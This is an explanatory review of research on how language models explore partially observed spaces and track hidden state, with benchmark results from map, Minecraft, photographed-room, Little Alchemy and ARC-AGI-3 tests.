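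The researchers compared several kinds of memory. In one condition, the model keeps every earlier glimpse as an image. In another, it sees only the current glimpse and the notes it wrote earlier. A third adds coordinates to those notes, so they form a rough map. The table shows the two-digit results with plain notes. "Repeat visits" is the share of moves that return the window to a position it has already visited, and "strokes seen" is the share of the digits' ink the model has uncovered.

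| Model | Moves | Repeat visits | Strokes seen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.9 | 19.7% | 82.0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 25.4% | 80.5% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33.8 | 45.1% | 61.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3 | 13.6% | 55.9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.7 | 71.6% | 44.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5 | 33.0% | 42.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra made four times as many moves as Gemini 3.1 Pro but saw less of the map, because it spent most of them returning to places it had already seen. Adding coordinates to the notes reduced its repeat visits to 46% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 45% to 14%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly. With plain notes, agents sometimes wrote that they were exploring a new area and then moved to an old one, so mistakes about their own position probably caused some of the repeat visits.

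Some language models can avoid revisiting places they have already explored. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) adapts tests for rodents, including a maze with eight arms, four of them baited, where the agent has to collect all the bait without entering any arm twice. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial of this test, and the best open-weight model succeeded in 10%. The agent sees the whole layout in the standard version, so the result mainly shows that strong models can remember which arms they have visited.

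Some models in the digit task stopped much too early. With all the earlier images available, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered after an average of 11 moves in the two-digit task, having seen 40% of the strokes. Claude Fable 5's coverage also fell in this condition, from 82% to 69%. In 1,600 two-digit runs the researchers checked, 323 answers named only one digit. In 238 of these, the agent hadn't seen any part of the other digit. It had mistaken the nearly blank space beside the first digit for the end of the sequence, usually after about 15 of its 78 steps.

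The right-hand column of the table is a poor measure of exploration, just as points were in the Treasure Rooms. Claude Fable 5 saw the most but was right only 18% of the time. When software combined its glimpses into one picture and showed it the result at the end, its accuracy rose to 69%. The moves were the same in both cases, so many of its original errors came from combining and reading the glimpses.

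Swapping the models further separates the ability to collect evidence from the ability to read it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 41% of the time when it read pictures assembled from its own glimpses, taken in the condition where all images were kept. It was right 74% of the time with pictures from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Sol had collected better evidence, although Gemini was better at reading it. More reasoning raised Sol's coverage from 35% to 76% in this condition, but only from 43% to 56% with plain notes.

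Gemini 3.7 Flash also explored more when it could write code. It wrote programs to stitch the glimpses together, used about 41 steps instead of 28, and identified both digits correctly in 63% of runs instead of 47%. In 92 of 100 runs, it saw at least three quarters of each digit. GPT-5.6 Terra gained little from similar tools. When it also had a memory that lasted between runs, it stored a method for assembling the picture but used it in only about 2% of runs.

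### GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft buildings

The newest models have been tested in much larger spaces. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) tested eight models on 180 tasks in Minecraft reconstructions of real places, including the White House, Hagia Sophia and part of Manhattan. The agent sees screenshots and has to visit a list of named places in order, finding doors, stairs and passages on the way. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 43.9%. The best open-weight model tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%.

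The in-game map marks the destinations, so an agent doesn't need to search everywhere for them, but it does have to discover how the spaces connect. Weaker models made familiar mistakes in doing this. In the White House, DeepSeek recognised that a passage was blocked, then spent more than two hours going back through nearby rooms until it ran out of steps. Astra went back to another doorway and reached the target room in 2.4 minutes. In Hagia Sophia, Claude Opus 5 walked past a visible opening to a staircase, tried the door at the end of the passage and left.

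Cao and colleagues also counted how often an agent stayed within one block of the same spot for ten turns or more. Astra spent 2.7% of its turns this way, while Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 51.7%, often inspecting the map and menus without moving. But longer reasoning can help an agent avoid wasted travel. When Claude Opus 5 ran at its highest reasoning setting instead of its lowest, its success rate rose from 35% to 51% and the distance it covered fell by more than half.

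In the tasks Astra completed, the reference route was on average about 63% as long as the one it took, so its routes could still be improved. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scores close to the maximum on many separate tests of acting in physical or simulated spaces when given a strong harness and enough steps, but that it still has difficulty recovering from failures and reasoning over long tasks.

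### No frontier explorer for comparison

None of these map tests compares the language models with a depth-first or frontier explorer. Sandfuchs and colleagues left such methods out because their rules forbid outside planning tools. They compared the models only with random moves and with the best possible result on a known map. *MNIST-PRO* and *Mine Odyssey* don't include a random player.

Tests that do include systematic explorers mostly leave out language models. Musil and colleagues, for example, tested a human player but no language model. *WISE* (2026) compares hand-written exploration rules inside a Minecraft agent. On a map of 128 by 128 blocks, its own method, which uses frontier exploration, covered 99% in 6,000 steps, while a rule based on visit counts covered 59% and mostly stayed near the starting point. These results show that the search rule matters a great deal on a large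 map, but they don't show how a model such as GPT-5 or Astra would compare.

*Failing to Explore* provides the closest substitute, a comparison with scripted rules, but its tasks involve searching for a high score rather than exploring a map. In one task, a small Qwen2.5 model often used most of its remaining tries near the first good peak it found.

The comparison would be easy to add to Sandfuchs's test, because a frontier explorer can run on the same text grids that the models read. The useful measure would be the number of moves each player needs to reveal, say, 90% of the cells. GPT-5 already reaches 100% coverage on the easy and medium grids, so only the number of moves could show how efficiently it searches them.

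## Do models keep track of what they have not yet seen?

A frontier explorer keeps a list of the places it has yet to see and stops when the list is empty. A language model has to work out from its context what it hasn't seen. It may be wrong about what is still hidden, or it may be right but choose badly where to look. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) calls these two parts of an agent's behaviour belief tracking and action selection. A failure in either could make an agent leave a half-searched room, so we can't tell which one failed just by watching it leave.

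### Twelve objects in three rooms

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that partly separates the two. The agent starts at a random spot in a building with three connected rooms, each measuring six squares by six and containing four objects. It is told the number of rooms and the names of all twelve objects, but not where anything is. At each step it can turn, go to an object it can see, and look at the 90° in front of it. It can stop exploring at any point, and must stop after 20 steps. Then it answers questions that require a good map, such as where the lamp is relative to the sofa, or what it would see after a given series of moves. The test has 100 buildings and 2,700 questions.

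Every building comes in two versions with the same layout. In the text version, the agent reads, for example, that a chair is "front-left" and "near" (within two squares). In the image version, it sees a rendered picture and has to judge directions and distances itself.

These rooms contain no rewards, and the only aim is to make a complete and accurate map in few steps. Attraction to a known reward, which seemed to limit models' exploration in the Treasure Rooms, therefore can't explain poor exploration here.

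The researchers also wrote two programs that explore the same buildings. Scout looks around in a full circle, then goes through a door and does the same in the next room. Strategist is for the text version. After looking around, it picks the object whose position is least certain, moves to where it can narrow that position down, and repeats these two steps until it has located everything in the room. In the "passive" condition, a model answers the questions after reading a program's record instead of exploring for itself.

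### How much is left to learn

For the text version, Zhang and colleagues measure exploration by information gain, on a scale from 0 to 1:

gain = 1 − Σᵢ log₂ Cᵢ ÷ (N log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of squares where an object could be at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of squares where object i could still be, given what the agent has observed. Software computes Cᵢ by ruling out the squares that conflict with the observations.

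Here N is 12 and M is 400, because the map is 20 squares by 20. Suppose the agent has located eight objects exactly, narrowed two down to 20 squares each, and learned nothing about the last two. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 1 = 0 bits for each of the first eight, log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits for each of the next two, and log₂ 400 ≈ 8.64 bits for each of the last two. That leaves 25.9 of the original 103.7 bits, so the gain is 0.75.

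The calculation uses only what the agent has observed. A model that forgets or misunderstands half of its observations still gets full credit for them, so the measure depends on the quality of the evidence, not on how well the model remembers or interprets it.

### Exploring alone and reading a script's record

All six models did worse when they had to explore for themselves. The table shows average scores out of 100.

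| Model | Text, script's record | Text, own exploration | Images, script's record | Images, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.6 | 36.8 | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 37.4 | 30.6 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 |

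The text comparison is a little unfair to models that explore on their own, because the Strategist keeps going until it has located every object, so its record contains more than a short walk could. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave two models the Scout's text record, which takes only about 9 steps. GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 with this record, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7. When GPT-5.2 explored on its own, it took 11.4 steps and scored 72.0, which is 18.4 points lower than with the Strategist's record. About 6.5 of those points reflect the Strategist's extra thoroughness, and the other 11.9 come from choosing a worse route than the Scout, a very simple program. Gemini 3 Pro did as well with the Scout's record as with the Strategist's, and scored about 5 points lower when it explored on its own.

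With images, the Scout again needed about 9 steps, while the models averaged between 13.6 and 19.6 and still scored lower.

The paper's claim that the gap grows with the number of rooms holds for GPT-5.2 and for Gemini with images, but not for Gemini in text. In text, GPT-5.2's gap grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four, while Gemini's shrank from 6.1 points with two rooms to 5.0 with three and 3.5 with four.

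Three people also took the test, on five text scenes and five image scenes. They averaged 86.7 in text, using 10.8 steps, and 96.4 with images, using 9.8 steps. With instruments such as protractors, they scored 99.0 in both. The sample is tiny, so the five-point gap between people and Gemini in text could easily be chance, but the 39-point gap with images is much too large for that. Unlike the models, which scored far lower with images than with text, people scored higher with images.

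The comparison holds the model and the questions fixed and changes the record of evidence, so it measures how much a model loses by having to collect its own evidence. It doesn't show why that evidence was worse. A model with poor beliefs about what it hasn't seen will also choose poor places to look, and the comparison doesn't separate that loss from losses with other causes.

### Early stopping and half-searched rooms

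The records of individual runs make the cause clearer. GPT-5.2 gained information quickly at first, then slowed down and often stopped too soon, having gathered less information than Gemini or Claude. When it noticed a new door, it tended to go there at once, leaving part of the current room unsearched. Gemini usually turned to scan the whole room before moving on, much as the Scout does. No model reached the full certainty of the Strategist.

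GPT-5.2 had a list of all twelve objects, so it could have checked whether any were missing. In text, though, seeing an object once isn't enough to locate it, because a description like "slightly far" covers everything from four to eight squares away. An agent that stops as soon as it has seen every object on the list will have only a rough map of where they are. The goal of using few steps may also have encouraged models to stop.

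Good evidence isn't enough for correct answers either. In the text setting, Claude gathered more information than GPT-5.2 but answered fewer questions correctly (65.9 against 72.0).

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models know what they haven't seen by showing them an empty map with a set of marked points and asking which ones they had not yet observed. The score combines the share of the model's chosen points that were correct with the share of all correct points that it chose, and 100 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 64.5 in text and 53.7 with images, while Gemini scored 79.2 and 70.2. GPT-5.2, which left rooms half searched, was therefore also worse at identifying the unsearched parts. This is a weak correlation because it rests on only two models, but it suggests that some of GPT-5.2's bad choices came from mistaken beliefs about what it had left to observe.

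### Maps that get worse

After every step, the researchers also asked these two models for a map, written as a list of the positions and facing directions of all the objects they had seen. At the end of exploration, the maps scored about 80 out of 100 with text. With images, GPT-5.2's maps scored 32 and Gemini's scored 52.

The models later got some things wrong that they had first got right. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the position of each object already on the map was at least as accurate as one step earlier. In text, positions got worse in 32% of the checks for both models, although nothing in the building had moved. With images, they got worse in 44% of the checks for GPT-5.2 and 38% for Gemini. The researchers conclude that models overwrite correct facts with incorrect ones, so their beliefs become less accurate during the episode.

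This is probably partly true, but the measure is strict. It counts any worsening, however slight, and a model that redraws the whole map from vague descriptions will shift some of its guesses in the wrong direction by chance. The effect looks larger with images, where GPT-5.2 scored 72 for the positions of objects when it first saw them and 42 for positions in the final map. But the final score also goes down for every object missing from the map, so the drop reflects incomplete exploration as well as forgetting.

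### After four objects move

In a second phase, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects. The agent kept its record of the first visit, explored again and reported what had changed. The first two rows of the table are accuracy scores out of 100. The "pull" row is 0 if the remaining errors don't favour an object's old position and 100 if the model still places the object exactly where it was.

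| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Identifying turned objects | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Steps taken | 6.9 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| Steps after seeing the last changed object | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Pull towards the old position | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Turned objects that keep their old direction on the map | 5.5% | 7.9% | 68.9% | 51.1% |

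In text, both models found nearly all the changes and stopped almost as soon as they had seen the last one. With images, they often missed changes in plain view. GPT-5.2 took six more steps on average after every changed object had come into view, searching for something it had failed to notice.

Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia, the tendency to keep an old belief despite new evidence. The figures for facing direction are poor evidence of it. Objects could face four ways, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the two models scored only 34 and 44 on objects they were seeing for the first time. A model may therefore have kept its earlier answer because it couldn't read the new direction from the picture. The bias towards old positions is stronger evidence of inertia, especially for GPT-5.2, because the models were much better at judging positions.

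### What a drawn map can show

All the findings about decay and inertia rely on maps that the models drew on request, and a model may not use such a map when it acts or answers.

When the researchers supplied the true map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so a good map contains what the task requires. Scores fell slightly when the models had to draw their own map before answering, which suggests that the drawn map is not a faithful copy of what the model relies on. Zhang and colleagues accept that the drawing loses information and treat the drawn map as a diagnostic signal. Runs with better maps tended to have better answers, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.47 in text and 0.57 and 0.65 with images. The text correlations account for only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

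Models can also report their situation correctly and still choose a bad action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid with a key and a locked door. The whole grid was visible, so there was nothing to explore. In three examples from the paper, the model chose to walk into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same position, it correctly said the way was blocked.

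They also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and calculated how much worse its action was than the best action under those beliefs. Reasoning before acting made the model's actions fit its estimated beliefs better, reducing this loss from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale. But the beliefs looked vaguer after reasoning, since the model's exact square could be recovered from its activations only 13% of the time, down from 35%. The loss figures are rough because they rely on estimated preferences that predicted the model's actions less than half the time.

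A model's drawing may therefore omit information the model has, and its actions may contradict what it correctly reports.

### Predicting a hidden process by watching

Language models can do very well with hidden states when they have no choices to make. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Its hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. To predict the next symbol, an observer has to infer from the earlier ones which state the process is probably in.

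*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested open Qwen and Llama models on sequences generated by hidden Markov models, without training them on the task. The sequences came from 234 different processes with up to 64 hidden states and were up to 2,048 symbols long. The benchmark was a method that was given the true probabilities, which the language models had to infer from the sequence. In many settings, the language models' accuracy approached the benchmark as the sequence got longer, and they learned faster and more reliably than the standard statistical methods.

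The gap was larger when the process was very random or when its state changed slowly, so that observations from long ago still mattered. The same contrast appeared with real animals. In one experiment, mice turned a wheel towards a picture for a drop of water. After more than 1,000 trials, a language model predicted the mice's choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model designed by neuroscientists. In another experiment, rats had to learn from rewards alone which of two sides was better while the odds drifted. The language model's predictions of the rats' choices hardly improved with more data and stayed well behind those of the best specialised model.

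So even fairly small language models can extract a good deal about a hidden state from a long record, but this does not show that they maintain a belief in the sense of POMDP theory. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked inside such models to find out how they do it. They could read the correct belief from a Qwen model's activations with a simple linear formula. They then replaced parts of the activations with values from a different sequence to see which parts changed the prediction. The best match overall was a weighted combination of the last few symbols, rather than a belief that the model updates step by step. The correct belief was also readable in a small OLMo model, but replacing the activations that contained it did not steer the prediction at all.

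A short window of recent symbols predicts well if old observations soon lose their relevance, but in a building where nothing moves, an observation from the first step is as useful as one from the last. The success with hidden Markov models is therefore weaker evidence of map-keeping than it first seems, and the weaker results for slowly changing states also suggest this. The tasks also differ in that language models are trained to continue sequences but not to choose what to observe.

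### Stating a belief and acting on it

Other researchers have asked models for probabilities directly. The tiger problem is the smallest case, and two details of Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiment help show where GPT-4o went wrong.

The first is the instruction to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. It doesn't justify the model opening a door too early, because after one growl, listening still has a higher expected immediate reward than opening either door.

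The second is a control run in which the software never updated the belief, so the prompt always gave the two doors equal odds. GPT-4o kept listening, which was a sensible response to a stated probability of 50%, and 23 of 25 episodes ran out of time. Without help, it failed to turn a single growl into a probability and work out what that probability implied.

In games where players hide information from each other, small open models have trouble both forming correct beliefs and acting on the beliefs they state. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares their stated beliefs with those a player should hold against an opponent who plays perfectly. Matching the correct beliefs would have required moving 25% to 29% of the probability the models assigned to different possibilities, compared with about 35% if they had called all possibilities equally likely. In situations where the actions depended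 on the state of the game at all, Qwen's and Mistral's actions agreed with their stated beliefs 17 to 19 percentage points more often than chance, while OLMo's did no better than chance.

Recent reasoning models are much better at the calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested belief updating in Twenty Questions and in a game where the model runs experiments to identify the class of an invented protein. The protein names and probabilities are new in every game, so a model can't rely on what it knows about real proteins.

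Their design separates errors in updating beliefs from errors in choosing experiments. One ideal reasoner receives the same experimental results as the language model and computes what the model should believe. A second ideal reasoner also chooses its own experiments. The model's distance from the first measures how badly it updates its beliefs, and its distance from the second measures its overall shortfall.

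Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning models computed the correct beliefs exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct beliefs on problems that have no exact solution. GPT-4o's failure on the tiger problem is therefore a poor guide to what current models can calculate.

The protein world provides a finite list of classes and a starting probability for each, which an agent in a game with unstated rules doesn't have. In the earlier experiment, Guiomar and colleagues also found that reasoning improved the conclusions models drew from evidence much more than it improved their choice of what to observe.

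### Newer models in photographed rooms

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar split to 23 models, including several from autumn 2026. The agent moves between real photographs of an indoor scene for up to 40 steps and then answers several questions about distances and directions. Its context keeps only the starting photograph, the eight most recent ones, and a written record of its moves and positions.

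The researchers asked the same models the same questions using photographs from a random walk and, separately, photographs from the shortest route that shows everything needed. They also tested the random walk with only the starting photograph and the last eight, which is what the exploring agent receives.

| Model | Own exploration | Random walk, all photographs | Random walk, last eight | Ideal route |
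|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 67.5 |

Only three of these models beat the random walk with all its photographs, and not by much. With equal memory, the top four beat it by 12 to 26 points, so they clearly search with a purpose. Every model in the table except Luna also saw the complete evidence significantly more often than a random walk of the same length. Of the 17 open and specialised models, 12 saw it significantly less often than the random walk, because they went back and forth between a few views or turned on the spot.

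Forgetting affects some models much more than others. When the photographs with the relevant evidence had dropped out of the context, Opus's score on those questions fell from 0.87 to 0.83, while Terra's fell from 0.78 to 0.26. Terra's low score came mostly from declining to answer. It declined 71% of these questions and was right on about 89% of the rest.

The Claude models have a different weakness: they stop early. Their median was between 11 and 17 of the 40 allowed steps, and they never used all 40. Even a random walk reaches all the evidence in 56% of episodes after 40 steps, compared with 37% after 20.

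In 37% of its episodes, or about 85, Opus wrote that it had never seen one of the objects in the questions and then answered anyway. In one episode it wrote "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Guessing is reasonable because declining an answerable question scores nothing, but giving up the search is harder to justify because extra steps don't lower the score. In some of these episodes no search would have helped, because the researchers had removed the object from every view for 63 of the questions. That still leaves at least 22 episodes in which Opus could have found the missing object but stopped looking with steps left.

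## Can models work out unstated rules by experiment?

In the photographed rooms, Opus at least knew it was looking for a table. When nobody has stated the rules or the goal, the player first has to think of what they might be. A language model's general knowledge should give it an advantage over the classical methods in this.

### Five hundred attempts at alchemy

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, tested this with Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time to make others. For example, water and fire make steam, and two villages make a city. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which 3,452 work, or about one in 75. Each pair always gives the same result, so a player learns nothing by trying it again.

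Each model had 500 attempts. Its prompt contained the rules of play, the elements it had found so far and the record of its earlier attempts.

| Player | Elements found, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Each of the ten pairs that can be made from the four starting elements produces a different new element. A player that tried each pair once would find ten new elements in ten attempts, more than Llama 3.1 8B found in 500.

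The human average of 42 elements is a weaker benchmark than it looks. It comes from 29,493 people who played for as long as they liked, and 90% of them stopped before their 500th attempt. They made about 4.7 million attempts in total, or 159 each on average. If the average of 42 includes those who stopped early, as it seems to, then GPT-4o made about three times as many attempts as the average person but found fewer elements, and o1's lead over people is smaller than the table suggests.

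GPT-4o often repeated pairs it had already tried. When the researchers told it to check its past attempts, reason step by step and prefer elements that could open up new possibilities, it still repeated itself and found 43 elements on average. They count the instructions as a failure because the improvement wasn't statistically significant, but with so few runs, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

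### Uncertainty and empowerment

Two different reasons could lead a player to pick an element. One is that the player has hardly used it. Pan and colleagues measure this uncertainty as

U = √(log T ÷ (t + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number that used this element. It works much like the bonus in the upper confidence bound rule. After 100 attempts, an element that the player has never used has an uncertainty of 2.15, and one used 19 times has 0.48.

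The other reason is that the element could lead to many more. This is empowerment, the value of an action for what it makes possible later. In this game, "human" leads to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of a pair is the probability that it works, multiplied by the average empowerment of what it might produce:

E(pair) = P(works) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × E(i)

If we use those counts as the values, a pair with an even chance of making a human is worth 0.5 × 83 = 41.5, while a pair certain to make an alien is worth 1. A player who goes only by uncertainty would treat the two pairs alike if their ingredients were equally unfamiliar. This matters little at the start, when every pair works, but a great deal once the player has fifty elements and most pairs do nothing.

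The researchers then calculated how well uncertainty and empowerment each predicted which elements a player would choose. People used both. GPT-4o and the two Llama models relied mostly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight. o1 gave both more weight than people did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led the older models to try more new pairs, but most of these failed. It didn't change the weight they gave empowerment.

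Judging empowerment in this game depends on knowing what things are. A player can guess that a city offers more possibilities than a puddle without having tried either. Meaningful names gave models the same advantage in some of the bandit tasks. Here they also make o1's result harder to interpret, because recipes for Little Alchemy 2 are online, and a model that remembered some of them would seem to have an excellent sense of empowerment. A version with the same rules but invented names would help to separate memory of the recipes from a sense of empowerment.

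### Does the model decide too early?

The "too fast" in the title refers to processing inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers before it produces each word, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activity with a set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked in each layer for the unit that best matched uncertainty and the one that best matched empowerment.

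The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The unit that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model has in effect chosen before it evaluates what an element might lead to.

I don't think the evidence supports so strong a conclusion. Uncertainty as defined here depends only on how often an element has been used, which a model can estimate from repeated words in its context. Empowerment depends on what the element means and what it might lead to. Since uncertainty is simpler, I would expect it to appear in earlier layers even in a model that used both well. And because these models favour elements they have rarely used, any unit that tracks use will also predict their choices, regardless of the layer at which the choice becomes fixed.

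The researchers also switched off single units by setting their activity to zero. Without the empowerment unit, the model's choices depended even less on empowerment than before. This result shows that the unit has some influence, but if anything it is evidence against the idea that the model has decided by layer 72. Without the uncertainty unit, most of the model's answers were invalid, so the test couldn't isolate the unit's effect on exploration. A more direct test would transplant activity from one game situation into another, layer by layer, to find the point after which the choice no longer changes.

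The behaviour of reasoning models is better evidence that thinking longer helps. DeepSeek-R1 reached roughly the human level. At its 200th attempt, with 48 elements, it reviewed its past failures, identified "city" and "water" as an untried combination, and predicted that they might make a port or a harbour. The prediction was wrong. When a model writes down such a prediction, the text becomes input to the first layer for the next word, so information that arises in later layers can still affect what follows. This is a plausible reason why reasoning models do better, though they also differ from GPT-4o and Llama in their training. Pan and colleagues say that the underlying cause remains unclear.

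### Choosing a test that rules something out

Little Alchemy rewards good guesses, but it has no general rule that would predict the results of many pairs at once. In *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?*, Ke, Sawyer and colleagues (2024) studied a task that does have such a rule. Given a set of objects, the model chooses what to try next and uses the results to work out which features earn a reward. The models' choices were close to the most informative ones possible when a single feature determined the reward, but fell short of that when the reward depended on a conjunction of features.

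A small example shows why conjunctions are harder. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and the player tests one object at a time. If the rule names one colour or one shape, there are eight possibilities, and each test checks two of them. A player that starts with objects sharing neither colour nor shape needs at most four tests. If the rule names a colour and a shape together, there are sixteen possibilities, and each test checks only one. The player needs about 8.4 tests on average and sometimes 15, and has to remember a long series of failed tests to avoid repeating them.

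So some of the drop comes from the task itself and would affect even a perfect player. But the models also did worse than a perfect player would, which Ke and colleagues attribute partly to how the models turned the task description into a strategy and partly to how well they used the record in their context. Asking a model to check and correct its own reasoning helped with conjunctions. In a simulated 3D room, the models gathered information about as well as in text, though they sometimes drew wrong conclusions because they had misidentified an object.

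In this experiment, the model is told what kind of rule to look for. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that attracted the most attention in 2026, withholds that information too.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small puzzle games. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. The player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, though each game allows only some of these actions. Nothing changes between turns. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

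The instructions to the model begin with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They don't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys or the use of green for "go". The game therefore has neither the misleading labels that defeated some models in bandits nor the helpful ones that guide a player through Little Alchemy. The model can draw only on very general knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things can bounce off or block one another, and that some pursue goals.

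In the two earlier ARC benchmarks, the solver also had to infer an unstated rule, but was given several worked examples of it. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to produce its own examples by acting. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. This resembles Guiomar and colleagues' finding that models were good at drawing conclusions and worse at choosing what to observe. But the ARC-AGI-3 player also has to find the goal and carry out long plans. The Foundation also suspects that frontier models had absorbed a lot of ARC-1 and ARC-2 material in training, which would inflate the ARC-AGI-2 score.

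A player is unlikely to solve a level by acting at random. The Foundation aims for this to happen no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for first levels (the chance is 1 in 355 for the first level of one public game). To estimate these odds, its software maps the states that a player can reach from the start of a level and the actions that connect them. A player could in principle do the same and search the map until it found a win, but the scoring is designed to make this a poor strategy.

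### How the score works

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses someone in the upper middle as the baseline. Among five finishers, that is the third. If the baseline player took h actions and the model took a, then the model's score for the level is

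min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning, writing notes and running code don't count as actions. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

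The score depends on how far a model gets and how few actions it uses. A model that finishes every level with twice the baseline's actions scores 25%, less than the 40% for a model that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck. The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. A model would get that score by finishing only the first level of each five-level game, using between three and four times as many actions as the baseline.

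A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person would get. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses another 55 semi-private games to test models through the companies' own interfaces, and reserves the last 55 for its competition. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones rely on largely different mechanics, so public and semi-private scores can't be compared. The official leaderboard uses only the semi-private games.

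### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows semi-private scores. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which appears in the Foundation's results from September, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. The June figure comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten). Most of the paired scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released in December.

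| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

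(The official list gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. Since its standard score is 81.2%, the higher one presumably comes from the adapter.)

The standard column is the most useful for judging whether the models themselves improved, because the way they keep notes is roughly the same throughout. The figures in that column rise from 0.50% to 81.2%. Memory supplied by the harness can't explain this increase, though better note-taking by the models may be part of it.

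The improvement isn't universal. In autumn 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%. But DeepSeek's model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so it could often find a rule when someone else had chosen the examples.

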